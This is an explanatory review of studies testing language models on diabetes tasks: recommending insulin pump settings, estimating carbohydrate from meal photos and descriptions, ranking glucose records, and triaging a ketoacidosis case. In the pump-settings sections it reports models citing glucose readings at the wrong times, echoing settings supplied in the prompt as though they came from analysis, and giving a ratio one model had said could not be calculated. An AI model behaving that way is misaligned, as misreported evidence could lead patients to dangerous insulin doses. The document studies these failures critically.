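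Diabetes educators and software can make some changes to insulin settings instead of a doctor. *Insulin dose adjustment policy for certified diabetes care and education specialists* (Leverenz, Horton and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol under which diabetes educators, with support from endocrinologists, adjusted young people's doses from CGM data. After a year, the patients spent less than 2% of the time below 70 mg/dL on average, and 64% had an HbA1c under 7%. Healio (2023) reported a trial in which an algorithm set and adjusted the pump settings of 33 adults.

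### Three pump users and five models

Tim Street, who writes the blog Diabettech and develops a version of the open-source system AndroidAPS, tested language models on this task in a study he published on 22 April 2026. He used a week of 5-minute glucose readings and hourly device summaries from each of three people with automated systems. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

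Street asked each model to give basal rates over 24 hours, an insulin sensitivity factor (ISF), an insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio (ICR) and a duration of insulin action, and to support them with evidence from the data. He made each request 50 times. At first he deliberately left out which system the person used, their current settings and their type of insulin. The table compares the users' own settings with those two of the models gave as typical when Street provided no data.

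| | ISF (mg/dL per unit) | ICR (grams per unit) |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidAPS user | 91 to 163 | 21 to 26 |
| Trio user A | 90 to 115 | 15 |
| Trio user B | 45 | 7.5 |
| "Typical" settings, no data | About 50 to 60 | About 12.5 |

Trio is another open-source system. Ranges appear where a user's settings change over the day.

The models tended to give these three people similar settings. By Street's measure, the users' insulin sensitivity factors (ISFs) spanned 79 mg/dL per unit. Claude Sonnet 4.6's recommendations spanned 63, but Claude Opus 4.7's spanned only 8, although Opus cost 4.6 times as much to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recommended an ISF of 49 to 51 for all three. In 90% of cases, a model's recommendation was closer to its own average across the three users than to the user's actual setting.

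Street concludes that the models were mostly reproducing typical values from their training text. A careful human might also stay close to the average when there is little data, and for the ICR that would be reasonable. But the records contained some evidence about the ISF, and even the crude rule of dividing 1,800 by total daily insulin distinguishes between people better than a constant 50. By that rule, an ISF of 45 corresponds to about 40 units of insulin a day and an ISF of 163 to about 11.

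A typical ISF is dangerous for someone who is very sensitive to insulin. Suppose the AndroidAPS user has a glucose of 210 mg/dL and a target of 110 at the time of day when their ISF is 163. They need 100 ÷ 163, or 0.6 units. With an ISF of 50, the formula gives 2.0 units, enough to lower their glucose by about 326 mg/dL, which is more than the starting value of 210. An automated pump would reduce its basal delivery as glucose fell, but it couldn't remove the insulin already given.

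For Trio user B, an ISF of 50 would make little difference, because the same correction would be 2.0 units instead of 2.2. The typical ICR would do more harm, because the dose for a 60-gram meal would be 4.8 units instead of 8, leaving glucose about 144 mg/dL higher than intended.

### How much the study can show

Three people are too few to say how often this happens among pump users. Street worked alone and used Claude Code, an Anthropic product, to analyse the data and draft the text, and two of the five models he tested are also Anthropic's. Of the six predictions he registered in advance, one was confirmed and two were partly confirmed. The finding about typical values was not one of the six. Street also wrote the DTN-UK statement on language models, so its warning about AI-suggested pump settings does not independently support his results.

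The number of calls is unclear too. Diabettech gives a total of 1,950, but the runs it lists add up to 1,350 (750 without the users' settings and 600 with them). The questions about typical settings may account for some of the remaining 600 calls.

A more important limitation is that the users' own settings served as the correct answers. All three people had stable HbA1c and time in range, but an automated system can hide a poor setting by compensating for it. DiabetesNet's *AID and Pump Settings Tool For Better Glucose Control* calls suboptimal settings "standard". A model that disagreed with a user could therefore have been right. However, a model that recommends the same ISF to all three is still wrong for at least one of them, since user B needs roughly twice as much insulin per correction as the other two.

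The models recommended a duration of insulin action of 4 or 5 hours to people whose systems were set to 9 or 10. The discrepancy is less serious than it looks, because DiabetesNet puts the best duration for tracking insulin on board at 4.5 to 6 hours for current rapid-acting insulins. But the right setting depends on the curve that a particular system uses to estimate active insulin, and Street hadn't told the models which system was in use.

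### What changed when the models knew the settings

Street then repeated the test with the person's system and current settings in the prompt. Every model now recommended a duration of 9 or 10 hours for every user. The share of ICR recommendations within 10% of the user's own setting rose from almost zero to between 58% and 98%. For the ISF, agreement improved by 15 to 52 percentage points in most cases.

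The better ICR figures can't have come from the data, at least for the two users who didn't log carbohydrate. In the first test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that "ICR cannot be meaningfully calculated from this dataset", but it recommended an ICR anyway. When the prompt included the current setting, the model stayed close to that value and explained that there were no meal records. Street calls this "anchor substitution" because the model replaced a typical value with the one in the prompt.

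This is a problem for anyone who asks a chatbot to check their settings. If their ICR is wrong and the chatbot recommends almost the same number, they may take that as confirmation. A stricter test would give the models a false ICR and see whether they followed it. Street still advises users to name their system and current settings, mainly because the duration is far off without them. That is sensible, as long as users don't assume the ICR is right because the chatbot agrees with it.

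The result was different for basal rates, which the data could support best. Some of these recommendations got worse when the models were given the settings, and Street suspects that the models were repeating information from the prompt instead of analysing the glucose trace. That explanation doesn't fit well if the prompt included the basal rates, because the users' own rates were the reference and a model that repeated them would have scored better.

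### Glucose values at the wrong time

The models cited specific readings to support their recommendations. In a typical citation, a model gave a fall in glucose from 110 to 85 mg/dL at 16:34 as a reason to lower the basal rate in that hour. Street checked every citation against the sensor data. No model quoted more than two-thirds of its glucose values correctly, and the worst got up to 70% wrong. Giving the models the user's settings made almost no difference to the error rate.

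Most of the wrong values appeared in the week's data, but at another time. The time matters for basal rates because a reading of 65 may be a reason to reduce overnight insulin if it occurred at 3 a.m., but not if it occurred at 3 p.m. Someone who searched the file for "65" would find it and might wrongly accept the advice. To catch the error, they would need to look up the glucose value at the time the model gave. GPT-5.4 never cited a time that wasn't in the data, but the glucose value it gave for that time could still be wrong.

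According to Diabettech, all five models identified real patterns, including overnight lows, rises after meals and the effects of changing the pump's infusion site. Their failures came when they had to turn those patterns into numbers for a particular person.

### ChatGPT's insulin doses in gestational diabetes

Some studies use clinicians' decisions as the reference instead. In *AI in Action*, Murphy, Allshouse and colleagues (2026) used the records of 60 patients with gestational diabetes who had needed insulin. They entered each patient's stage of pregnancy, weight and glucose values into ChatGPT (version not stated) and asked for a starting regimen. ChatGPT's total daily dose was on average 13.3 units higher than the clinician had prescribed (95% confidence interval 7.7 to 18.9). The average difference was 23.7 units for patients who started insulin in the second trimester and 10.1 units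 for those who started in the third.

Two to three weeks later, the clinicians had raised their doses by an average of 10.9 units, which brought them close to ChatGPT's original recommendation. ChatGPT's new recommendation was 1.6 units above the clinicians' dose, a difference that could be due to chance. Murphy and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's doses might reach treatment goals sooner.

The agreement at later visits is weak evidence for this. By then the researchers had given ChatGPT the current doses as well as the new glucose values, so it may have stayed close to the dose in the prompt, as the models did in Street's study. The match with ChatGPT's first recommendation doesn't have that problem, but insulin needs often rise as pregnancy advances, and a dose that suits someone at 33 weeks could be too much at 30. Large errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average.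 Nobody took the doses ChatGPT recommended, so the study can't show whether they would have caused hypoglycaemia.

An insulin recommendation that differs from a clinician's is not necessarily wrong, because clinicians also differ from one another. *The glucose management of gestational diabetes in the UK*, a national survey, found considerable variation in how fast clinics raise insulin and little evidence to support any particular starting dose. Turlea, Randhawa and colleagues (2026), in *Association between weight/body mass index and insulin dose requirements in gestational diabetes*, describe starting and adjusting insulin as difficult in the short time before birth. In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, two senior endocrinologists recommended hourly doses that differed by about 2 units on average from the doses clinicians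 had given, though the endocrinologists could see how glucose had responded.

Clinicians have good reason to start with a low insulin dose, because too large a first dose can cause hypoglycaemia before anyone knows how the patient responds. In pregnancy, though, waiting to raise the dose is also risky, since high glucose can make the baby grow too large.

A trial reported at the same conference suggests a way to reach normal fasting glucose faster without a high first dose. *A RCT of Patient-Led Insulin Titration* (Wang, Grobman and colleagues, 2026) randomised 56 people with gestational diabetes. One group started on 10 units of long-acting insulin a night and changed the dose by 2 units each day if fasting glucose was outside 70 to 95 mg/dL. Clinicians adjusted the other group's insulin weekly. The first group reached normal fasting glucose in 1.8 weeks on average, compared with 2.5 weeks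 in the second, although mean glucose before delivery was similar. In the first group, 6.5% of babies were large for gestational age, compared with 39.3% in the second, but this difference needs confirmation in a bigger trial.

Experts can also judge a recommendation directly instead of comparing it with someone's prescription. In *Personalized Diabetes Treatment Support Using Large Language Models*, five endocrinologists rated 300 treatment recommendations from models trained on patient records. The average ratings were high, but at least one endocrinologist considered 32 of the recommendations potentially risky. An average dose difference like the one in the ChatGPT study could easily hide such cases.

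### Apps that send pump data to a chatbot

Developers have started to build this kind of review into apps. TuneMyBG, an Android app that cost £4.49 a month, put up to 30 days of data and the user's AndroidAPS settings into a file. The user pasted the file and four fixed prompts into any chatbot, then pasted the answer back into the app, which displayed a verdict on each of 23 settings. Diabettech used the app in its August 2026 test of eleven models, and almost every figure the models quoted was in the file.

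More accurate reading of the data did not make the advice consistent. In 20 of 48 conversations about the same record, DeepSeek V4 Pro changed the insulin sensitivity factor (ISF) from the current setting of 56, to fourteen different values between 30 and 180. For a reading 100 mg/dL above target, an ISF of 30 gives 3.3 units of insulin and an ISF of 180 gives 0.6, compared with 1.8 at the current setting. The file also listed temporary sensitivity values between 38 and 124 that the pump system had calculated, and DeepSeek may have confused these with the setting.

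Gemini 3.6 Flash lowered the limit on insulin on board in 49 of 50 conversations, most often to 7 units but sometimes to 4 and once to 15. It usually also advised higher overnight glucose targets. In about a fifth of the conversations, it left the targets unchanged and cut the midnight basal rate instead, citing the same evidence, that 18.5% of readings at 1 a.m. were below 70 mg/dL. GPT-5.6, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.6 never changed the safety limits. A user who asked only once would not know how much the answers could vary.

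Part of the problem was that the file's insulin total, about 20 units a day, included only boluses. With basal insulin, the real total was about 36. Gemini 3.6 Flash took 20 as the total in 49 conversations and often used it to justify lower limits. Claude Opus 5 worked out the right total in all eleven of the conversations that passed the app's check. To spot the bad data in August, it needed general knowledge about how pumps deliver insulin, the same sort of knowledge that had pulled models towards typical settings in April.

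The app's check would not have caught any of this. It tested whether all 23 rows were present and whether the chatbot had copied the current values correctly, but an ISF of either 56 or 180 would pass. Diabettech reports that the developer withdrew the app and refunded subscribers after Street published his results. Street's test used only his own record, and nobody independently established the correct settings, but the answers differed too much to all be right.

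GlycemicGPT, an open-source platform, connects a CGM and insulin pump directly to an AI model and presents the results only as suggestions. When its developer announced it in May 2026, one AndroidAPS user in the *GlycemicGPT* discussion asked what it offered that Nightscout and Autotune did not. Autotune adjusts pump settings using fixed rules, so the same record always produces the same result.

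LoopInsights, a proposed addition to Loop, sends summary statistics to a model of the user's choice and returns suggested changes to settings for particular hours. *LoopInsights AI-powered therapy settings analysis* (taylorpatterson-T1D, 2026) gives the example of raising the basal rate from 0.85 to 0.95 units an hour between 3 and 7 a.m. Loop's maintainers had not merged the code by May 2026. The developer of LoopInsights added several safeguards in response to Street's April study. These include a prompt instruction to suggest nothing when the data are insufficient, and a check that blocks any suggestion given with medium or high confidence if the model's reasoning mentions a gap such as missing meal data.

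Those safeguards address a real failure, but the prompt wrongly describes Loop as based on oref, the algorithm behind AndroidAPS and Trio. Loop uses a different algorithm. The app also recommends adjusting the ICR first, then the ISF and finally the basal rate, on the grounds that the most influential setting should come first. If the basal rate is wrong, this order can make the other two settings wrong as well.

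LoopInsights limits each change to 20% of the current value, which reduces the danger of a typical answer. For the user with an ISF of 163, the lowest ISF it could suggest is about 130. A correction meant to lower glucose by 100 mg/dL would then lower it by about 125 mg/dL instead of 326. But the limit applies to each change separately, and five such cuts in a row would bring the ISF down to about 53, so the user needs to check the effect of each change before accepting another. To help with this, the app records time in range and time below range before and after a change, and it can restore the old settings. Its test plan checks that suggestions appear with reasons and stay within the 20% limit, but not whether they are correct for the person.

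## Estimating carbohydrate for a meal dose

A correct insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio (ICR) still gives the wrong bolus if the user enters the wrong number of grams of carbohydrate. Counting carbohydrate means identifying the food, estimating how much of it there is, and knowing how much carbohydrate that amount contains. A chatbot working from a photograph has to do all three, while one given a written description that includes weights only has to do the last.

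### From grams to units

The dose error in units is the carbohydrate error in grams divided by the ICR. With an ICR of 10, counting 20 grams too many adds 2 units to the bolus. If the person's insulin sensitivity factor (ISF) is 50 mg/dL per unit, those 2 units lower glucose by 100 mg/dL more than intended. With an ICR of 20, the same miscount adds only 1 unit, but people with a higher ICR usually have a higher ISF too. At an ISF of 100, the extra fall is again 100 mg/dL.

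According to *Comparative accuracy of automated carbohydrate estimation using NutriDish and ChatGPT-5* (Lian, Lian and colleagues, 2026), errors of up to 10 grams generally have little effect on glucose. Errors of about 20 grams can raise the risk of both high and low glucose after the meal.

A chatbot can be wrong by the same amount every time (bias) or give different answers to the same question (variation). Suppose a meal contains 60 grams of carbohydrate and the insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio (ICR) is 10 grams per unit, so the right dose is 6 units. If a chatbot always answers 48 grams, the dose will be 1.2 units short and the user's glucose will be high after every such meal. Someone will probably eventually lower the ICR to 8, which cancels the chatbot's error because 48 ÷ 8 is 6 units. A second chatbot might answer anything from 40 to 80 grams and average 60. Its doses range from 2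 units too few to 2 too many, and no change to the ICR can correct that.

Changing the insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio (ICR) corrects for a biased carbohydrate estimate only if the bias is the same proportion of every meal. *An Evaluation of ChatGPT for Nutrient Content Estimation from Meal Photographs* (O'Hara, Kent and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4 on 38 meals in three sizes and found that its bias depended on portion size. The small, medium and large meals weighed 408, 581 and 798 grams on average, and ChatGPT-4 estimated 431, 426 and 530 grams. The large meals were nearly twice as heavy as the small ones, but its average estimate for them was only 23% higher.

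### One photograph, 500 answers

Tim Street's *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times*, published on Diabettech on 15 April 2026, is the largest test of variation in carbohydrate estimates. Street sent each of 13 food photographs to each of four models about 500 times, making 26,904 queries in total. He adapted the prompt from iAPS, an open-source automated insulin delivery system, and set the models' randomness close to the minimum.

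The answers still varied. The table shows the coefficient of variation (CV) of each model's estimates for a typical photograph. It also gives the gap between the highest and lowest estimate, converted to insulin at an ICR of 10.

| Model | Median CV | Median gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4% | 0.9 units | 13.6 units |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4% | 2.3 units | 16.6 units |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 10.3% | 2.9 units | 16.2 units |
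| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.0% | 4.7 units | 42.9 units |

The largest gap between estimates was for a photograph of paella, which Gemini 2.5 Pro put at anywhere from 55 to 484 grams of carbohydrate. At an ICR of 10, the dose would range from 5.5 to 48.4 units. Few users would believe the higher estimate, which equals the carbohydrate in about 600 grams of dry rice. Users would be less likely to notice an estimate of 110 grams for a meal containing 80, which would add 3 units to the dose.

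Each gap depends on the two most extreme of about 500 answers, so the coefficient of variation (CV) is a better guide to the variation a user would usually see.

To judge accuracy, Street needed to know what the meals contained. According to the study's preprint, which YeGoblynQueenne quotes on the discussion site Hacker News, he had no reference value for four restaurant dishes, including the paella. For four others he estimated the portions himself. The remaining five foods had packet labels or weighed portions, and Street used these to calculate how often an answer would lead to a large dose error:

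- Claude Sonnet 4.6 never caused an error of more than 2 units.
- GPT-5.4 caused an error of more than 2 units in 37% of answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 12%.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro caused an error of more than 5 units in 12% of answers. In the worst one, it overestimated a 34-gram meal by 113 grams, which would mean 11.3 units too many.

These percentages come from only five foods. Each food supplied about a fifth of the answers, so one badly judged food can add about 20 percentage points to a model's error rate. Testing five other foods could easily change the ranking.

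On average, all four models overestimated carbohydrate, which is more dangerous than underestimating it. A small part of the overestimate may arise because Street's reference values exclude fibre, as European labels do, whereas American labels include it in total carbohydrate.

### The cheese sandwich

One of the five foods was a sandwich made from two slices of thick white bread and some cheddar. The packet gave 20 grams of carbohydrate per slice and cheddar contains almost none, so the sandwich had 40 grams. At an ICR of 10 and an ISF of 50, the models' answers work out as follows:

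| | Estimate | Dose | Dose error | Effect on glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packet label | 40 g | 4.0 units | None | None |
| Claude and both Gemini models | About 28 g | 2.8 units | 1.2 too few | 60 mg/dL too high |
| GPT-5.4, on average | About 74 g | 7.4 units | 3.4 too many | 170 mg/dL too low |

Claude's 510 estimates had a coefficient of variation of only 0.3%, but every one was about 12 grams too low. The three models that all gave 28 grams probably based their estimates on a thinner slice with about 14 grams of carbohydrate.

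Diabettech advises users to ask three to five times and look at the spread. This would show that GPT-5.4's estimates varied a lot, but five answers of 28 grams from Claude would falsely reassure the user. Asking a second model wouldn't necessarily help, because three of the four gave the same wrong answer. The user also can't safely lower the ICR to compensate for the underestimate. An ICR of 7 would give the right 4 units for this sandwich, but it would make the dose about 43% too large for foods that Claude estimates accurately, such as the bakery cookie, where its average error was 1.9 grams.

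Better measurement of the food's shape may not solve this. In Diabettech's *Why is the cheese sandwich the downfall of AI carb counting* (June 2026), Street tried Carbetic, an app advertised with "3D scanning". It also underestimated the sandwich's carbohydrate content, which the user could have worked out from the bread packet.

The models also misnamed foods in 8 of the 13 photographs, but misnaming a food doesn't always lead to a wrong dose. Claude called a Bakewell tart a "Linzer torte" all 510 times, but both are jam tarts with almonds or other nuts. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrongly reported deli meat in the cheese sandwich in 17.4% of its answers. Diabettech warns that this could inflate the carbohydrate estimate, but deli meat contains very little carbohydrate, and the model's estimates for the sandwich were too low.

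### Stated confidence

Street's prompt also asked for a confidence score from 0 to 1 for every food item. If low scores went with large errors, an app could use the scores to warn the user or ask for more information.

The confidence scores were almost no use for judging whether an estimate was accurate. The two Gemini models averaged 0.91, Claude 0.80 and GPT-5.4 0.78. The correlation between confidence and accuracy, which is 0 when two things are unrelated, was −0.01 for Claude and no stronger than −0.17 for any model. Claude gave about 0.80 for both the cookie, which it got nearly right, and the sandwich. Its average error was 17.3 grams when its confidence was above 0.85, compared with 9.1 grams when its confidence was lower. That difference could come from one or two dishes, since only nine of the photographs had a reference value.

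This result is less surprising because the model generates "0.80" as text, the same way it generates "28 grams", and has no record of its past errors to compare with. Developers can train a model to report uncertainty more usefully. According to AJMC, NutriBench, Yao Qin's carbohydrate-counting tool, combines confidence scores with reinforcement learning (training that rewards better answers) to flag uncertain estimates. An easy way to check whether such a flag works is to compare the errors on flagged and unflagged meals.

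### Written descriptions with weights

Models do much better when the user supplies the weights. For *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting* (2026), Zagaroli, Caione and colleagues wrote 124 precise meal descriptions, such as 80 grams of whole wheat pasta with 10 grams of olive oil. Two children's diabetes doctors and a nutritionist agreed on the correct carbohydrate values, using American and Italian food tables. The researchers gave each description to the four chatbots in a new conversation in October and November 2025.

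| Model | Average error | Within 10 g, all meals | Within 10 g, meals over 50 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 2.7 g | 98.4% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8 g | 91.1% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.5 g | 89.5% | 70.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.0 g | 88.7% | 54.2% |

Zagaroli and colleagues conclude that the errors were within acceptable limits. This is fair for ChatGPT but too generous for the others on larger meals. The median meal contained only 30 grams of carbohydrate and some had almost none, so errors of more than 10 grams were unlikely. Only 24 meals had more than 50 grams. Claude was off by more than 10 grams on 11 of them, with an average error of 18.5 grams.

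ChatGPT was not the source of all the errors in its answers. The researchers listed 30 problems with the answers, a third of which were discrepancies with the clinicians' values or the food tables. They kept one answer per meal and did not measure how much repeated answers varied, so a user can't assume that ChatGPT would be as close every time.

ChatGPT-5 was less accurate with photographs. In August 2025, Lian and colleagues gave it pictures of 150 foods from Singapore, and a dietitian calculated the true carbohydrate values from weighed portions. The average error was 8.7 grams, and 69.3% of estimates were within 10 grams. The 98.4% figure came from different foods, so the gap between the two doesn't precisely measure how much accuracy falls with photographs. The photographs were also easier than most, because the researchers left out soups, drinks and dishes mixed with sauces.

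Type1Better's *Can AI count your carbs?* summarises a test that gave two older models, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced, different amounts of detail about the same meals. The error was 35 to 45% when the models had minimal information, such as the name of the dish, and about 13% when they had every ingredient and its weight. For a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, that would reduce the error from 21–27 grams to about 8 grams. In Street's cookie test, the error also fell once the chatbots knew the weight.

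The description has to be specific. Dry pasta has more than twice as much carbohydrate per gram as cooked pasta, so "80 grams of pasta" can lead to a large error if the model uses the figure for the wrong form. Zagaroli and colleagues recommend stating whether the weight is raw or cooked, naming the brand and listing sauces with their amounts. Someone who has weighed everything can also calculate the carbohydrate from labels, but the chatbot saves them looking up each ingredient, which is most useful for home cooking.

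### Two photographs of the same meal

Street sent each model the same image every time. At home, the camera angle usually varies between photographs of a meal, which adds a second source of variation. In *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management*, Wang, Lane and Waki (2026) measured both the variation between repeated estimates from one photograph and the variation between photographs of the same meal. They used 20 pairs of photographs, each pair showing one meal. Ten pairs differed in camera angle and ten in the arrangement of the dishes. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 estimated the nutrients in each photograph 60 times.

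If Y is a single estimate and μ the average of many estimates for one photograph, the expected squared difference between an estimate from photograph A and one from photograph B is:

E[(Y_A − Y_B)²] = (μ_A − μ_B)² + Var(Y_A) + Var(Y_B)

The first term on the right is the variation between photographs, and the other two are the variation within each photograph. Suppose photograph A averages 60 grams and photograph B 75 grams, both with a standard deviation of 4. The sum is 15² + 4² + 4² = 257, and its square root is about 16 grams. Averaging many answers to each photograph would remove the two small terms but leave the 15-gram difference, which the user can reduce only by taking more photographs.

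GPT-5.1's estimates varied more overall than those of the older GPT-4o, so users can't assume that a newer model is steadier. The two models were about equally consistent when given the same image again, but GPT-5.1's estimates changed more when the image changed. Moving the dishes affected GPT-4o's estimates more than moving the camera did, whereas GPT-5.1 was about equally sensitive to both. Claude's median CV of 2.4% in Street's study doesn't show how much its estimates would vary between photographs of the same plate.

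Wang and colleagues tested only the consistency of the estimates and did not compare them with true values. They suggest combining answers from several photographs and several requests, but acknowledge that this takes more effort and time and costs more. It is better to start a new conversation for each request, because a model that can see its first answer may stay close to it.

### How well people count

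Readers of Street's study objected that he had not tested people with diabetes on the same photographs. One wrote that the models cannot be called unsafe without that comparison, because people's own estimates may be worse.

People make large errors when estimating carbohydrate. In separate tests, people with diabetes underestimated it by 28 to 34%, and a group of 61 was only 59% accurate. Underestimating a 60-gram meal by 28 to 34% means missing 17 to 20 grams, or about 2 units of insulin at an ICR of 10. Even six experienced dietitians, working from photographs of 54 weighed meals, were wrong by 14.9 grams on average. GoCARB, a photo app that predates chatbots, was wrong by 14.8 grams on the same meals. ChatGPT-5's average error of 8.7 grams in Singapore was smaller than both, but the meals were different and probably easier.

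Baumgartner (2024) notes in *Carbohydrate estimation accuracy of two commercially available smartphone applications* that few studies have directly compared people with software at this task. The study used meals from a hospital kitchen to compare 53 people with type 1 diabetes against the apps SNAQ and Calorie Mama, neither of which is a general chatbot.

Two comparisons with dietitians did include a general model, but neither settles whether the model or the dietitians are more accurate. O'Hara and colleagues asked seven dietitians for quick estimates of 38 of the meals shown to ChatGPT-4. Agreement on carbohydrate among the dietitians and ChatGPT was poor, at 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and leaving out ChatGPT made no significant difference. The dietitians evidently disagreed with each other about as much as with the model. However, three of the seven never estimated carbohydrate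 in their work, and agreement does not measure accuracy. Mazzoldi, Mazzoldi and Mazzoldi, in *Humans vs. AI in Carb Counting*, compared GPT-4o with dietitians and other users of an app called Carbsnap. They took the dietitians' average as the correct answer, which favours the dietitians and can't reveal an error they all share.

Diabettech responded to the objection by saying that people are inaccurate but vary less than the models. This is plausible for someone who eats the same breakfast every day, makes the same mistake each time and has an ICR that already allows for it. The dietitians disagreed with one another, but that doesn't contradict a claim about how much one person's estimates vary. Street didn't measure that variation, so his study can't confirm the claim. His follow-up, Diabettech's *Almost AGI?*, argues that even the latest models have not yet been shown to beat people at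 the task.

A better test is whether patients' glucose improves when they use such a tool. Laesser and Barnard-Kelly (2025) report a trial in which adults with type 1 diabetes on automated insulin delivery used SNAQ to analyse their meals. Their glucose control improved without a significant change in time below range, and the benefit disappeared after they stopped using it. An automated system can correct part of an error in counting carbohydrate after the meal, so the result may not apply to people who inject every dose themselves.

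## Judging how serious a reading or symptom is

A chatbot can count the carbohydrate, average the readings and find every low, and still give bad advice if it misjudges which of those facts matters most or how soon the person must act. Suppose someone's glucose was below 54 mg/dL for 40 minutes at 3 a.m. and around 200 for five hours after lunch. The low was more dangerous, despite being much shorter, because a person who is asleep may not notice it in time to eat something. A summary that ranked problems by duration would put these two in the wrong order. GPT-4's summaries had a milder form of this fault, flagging trivial highs while sometimes leaving out lows, and chatbots advising parents often treated a high reading as urgent without warning about insulin on board.

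### The Glycemia Risk Index

Time in range can't express this difference, because it counts a reading of 50 and a reading of 190 as equally out of range. Klonoff, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Glycemia Risk Index (GRI) of Hypoglycemia and Hyperglycemia*, set out to measure how much worse experienced clinicians consider the first. They recruited 330 clinicians who each read at least 20 CGM records a month. The clinicians ranked 225 two-week records from adults on insulin, five at a time, from best to worst. Each record received 22 rankings, and the researchers looked for a formula that would predict the average from the standard AGP figures. The result was the Glycemia Risk Index (GRI):

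GRI = 3.0 × (% below 54) + 2.4 × (% from 54 to 69) + 1.6 × (% above 250) + 0.8 × (% from 181 to 250)

The best GRI is 0, and the score is capped at 100. Because of the weights, an hour below 54 mg/dL adds as much to the score as 3 hours 45 minutes between 181 and 250 mg/dL, and an hour from 54 to 69 mg/dL adds as much as 3 hours in that higher range.

These two invented records have the same time in range:

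| Share of readings | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 54 mg/dL | 0% | 4% |
| 54 to 69 | 0% | 6% |
| 70 to 180 | 70% | 70% |
| 181 to 250 | 30% | 20% |
| Above 250 | 0% | 0% |
| GRI | 24 | 42 |

Person B is low for almost two and a half hours a day, including nearly an hour below 54. But B, unlike A, meets the usual target for time above 180, and probably has a lower mean glucose and so a better-looking GMI. A chatbot that reported only time in range, time above range and GMI could get all three right and still wrongly rate B as doing better than A.

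Real records differ as much. Clinicians' rankings of records with about 70% time in range ran from 25 to 62 on a scale where 100 is worst. Across all 225 records, time in range was almost uncorrelated with time below 70 mg/dL (0.01). One person in the study was in range 55% of the time and another only 31%, but their glycemia risk index (GRI) scores were 75 and 76, because the first spent 15% of the time low and the second none.

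The GRI has limits that matter for a chatbot using it. It does not account for the time of day, so a low at 3 a.m. counts the same as one at 3 p.m. It also averages over the whole record. A single three-hour stretch below 54 is 0.9% of a fortnight, so it adds less than 3 points to the score and stays within the usual target of under 1%, but it could cause a seizure. Klonoff and colleagues describe the index as a screening score and had not validated it for children or in pregnancy. The index is also based on clinicians' opinions, not patients' later outcomes, and *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2026 review, still calls for studies of how well it predicts complications.

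### How language models rank glucose records

*What do LLMs value?* (Chandak, Healey and colleagues, 2026) used the GRI to study how language models make the same trade-off. Five commercial models were given summary figures for pairs of synthetic people with type 1 diabetes and asked to compare how well controlled their glucose was. The researchers used these comparisons to work out how each model ranked all the profiles, then measured how closely each ranking matched the GRI and time in range. The models received finished figures, so arithmetic errors could not explain a strange ranking.

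The newer models' rankings correlated more strongly with the GRI than the older models' did, across three types of insulin treatment. But when the researchers varied the profiles, they found cases in which models weighted mild lows and mild highs differently from the GRI. Chandak and colleagues warn that high average agreement can hide differences that matter to patients.

In the 225 records behind the GRI, the index had a correlation of −0.91 with time in range, so a model that looked only at time in range would still agree with the GRI about most pairs. It would go wrong on close pairs. For example, a person might spend 6% of one month between 54 and 69 mg/dL and 10% between 181 and 250, then reduce their insulin and spend the next month with no lows and 24% between 181 and 250. The GRI improves from 22 to 19, but time in range falls from 84% to 76%. A model that gave mild lows and mild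 highs equal weight would rate the second month as worse and might suggest raising the insulin dose again.

Disagreeing with the GRI isn't necessarily a mistake, since its weights are averaged from clinicians whose rankings differed. Someone who lives alone and no longer feels their lows has good reason to give mild lows more weight than the index does. A chatbot given only summary figures wouldn't know this about the person.

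### ChatGPT Health and a case of ketoacidosis

Someone with type 1 diabetes who feels sick and thirsty has to decide the same day whether to go to hospital. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health on such decisions from 9 to 11 January 2026, days after its launch. According to the study log, the underlying model was a "thinking" version of GPT-5-mini. *Nature Medicine* published the results in February.

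Clinicians wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine, and three doctors agreed on how urgent each one was. The researchers gave ChatGPT Health 16 versions of each case, for a total of 960 replies. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, any obstacle to getting care, and whether the message included a remark that might sway the answer, for example by playing down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health could not ask questions before choosing one of four letters, which stood for monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now.

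ChatGPT Health recommended something less urgent in 52% of replies to cases that needed the emergency department. It also gave overly urgent advice to 65% of patients who only needed to stay at home.

One of the emergencies was diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA). The patient was 23, had type 1 diabetes and had been very thirsty and urinating a lot that day. They felt slightly sick, with mild stomach discomfort, but were not confused and could keep down sips of water. Half the messages also included test results:

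| Test | Patient | Normal | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 320 mg/dL (17.8 mmol/L) | 70 to 100 mg/dL | Too little insulin |
| Beta-hydroxybutyrate | 2.8 mmol/L | Under 0.4 | Acids from burning fat are building up |
| Bicarbonate | 18 mEq/L | 22 to 29 | The body is using up its buffer against acid |
| Anion gap | 18 | 8 to 12 | There is extra acid in the blood |
| pH | 7.31 | 7.35 to 7.45 | The blood has become more acidic |

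Ramaswamy and colleagues classify this as DKA that needs emergency treatment. It is a mild or early case, since doctors commonly use a pH below 7.3 as the cut-off, but DKA can get much worse within hours.

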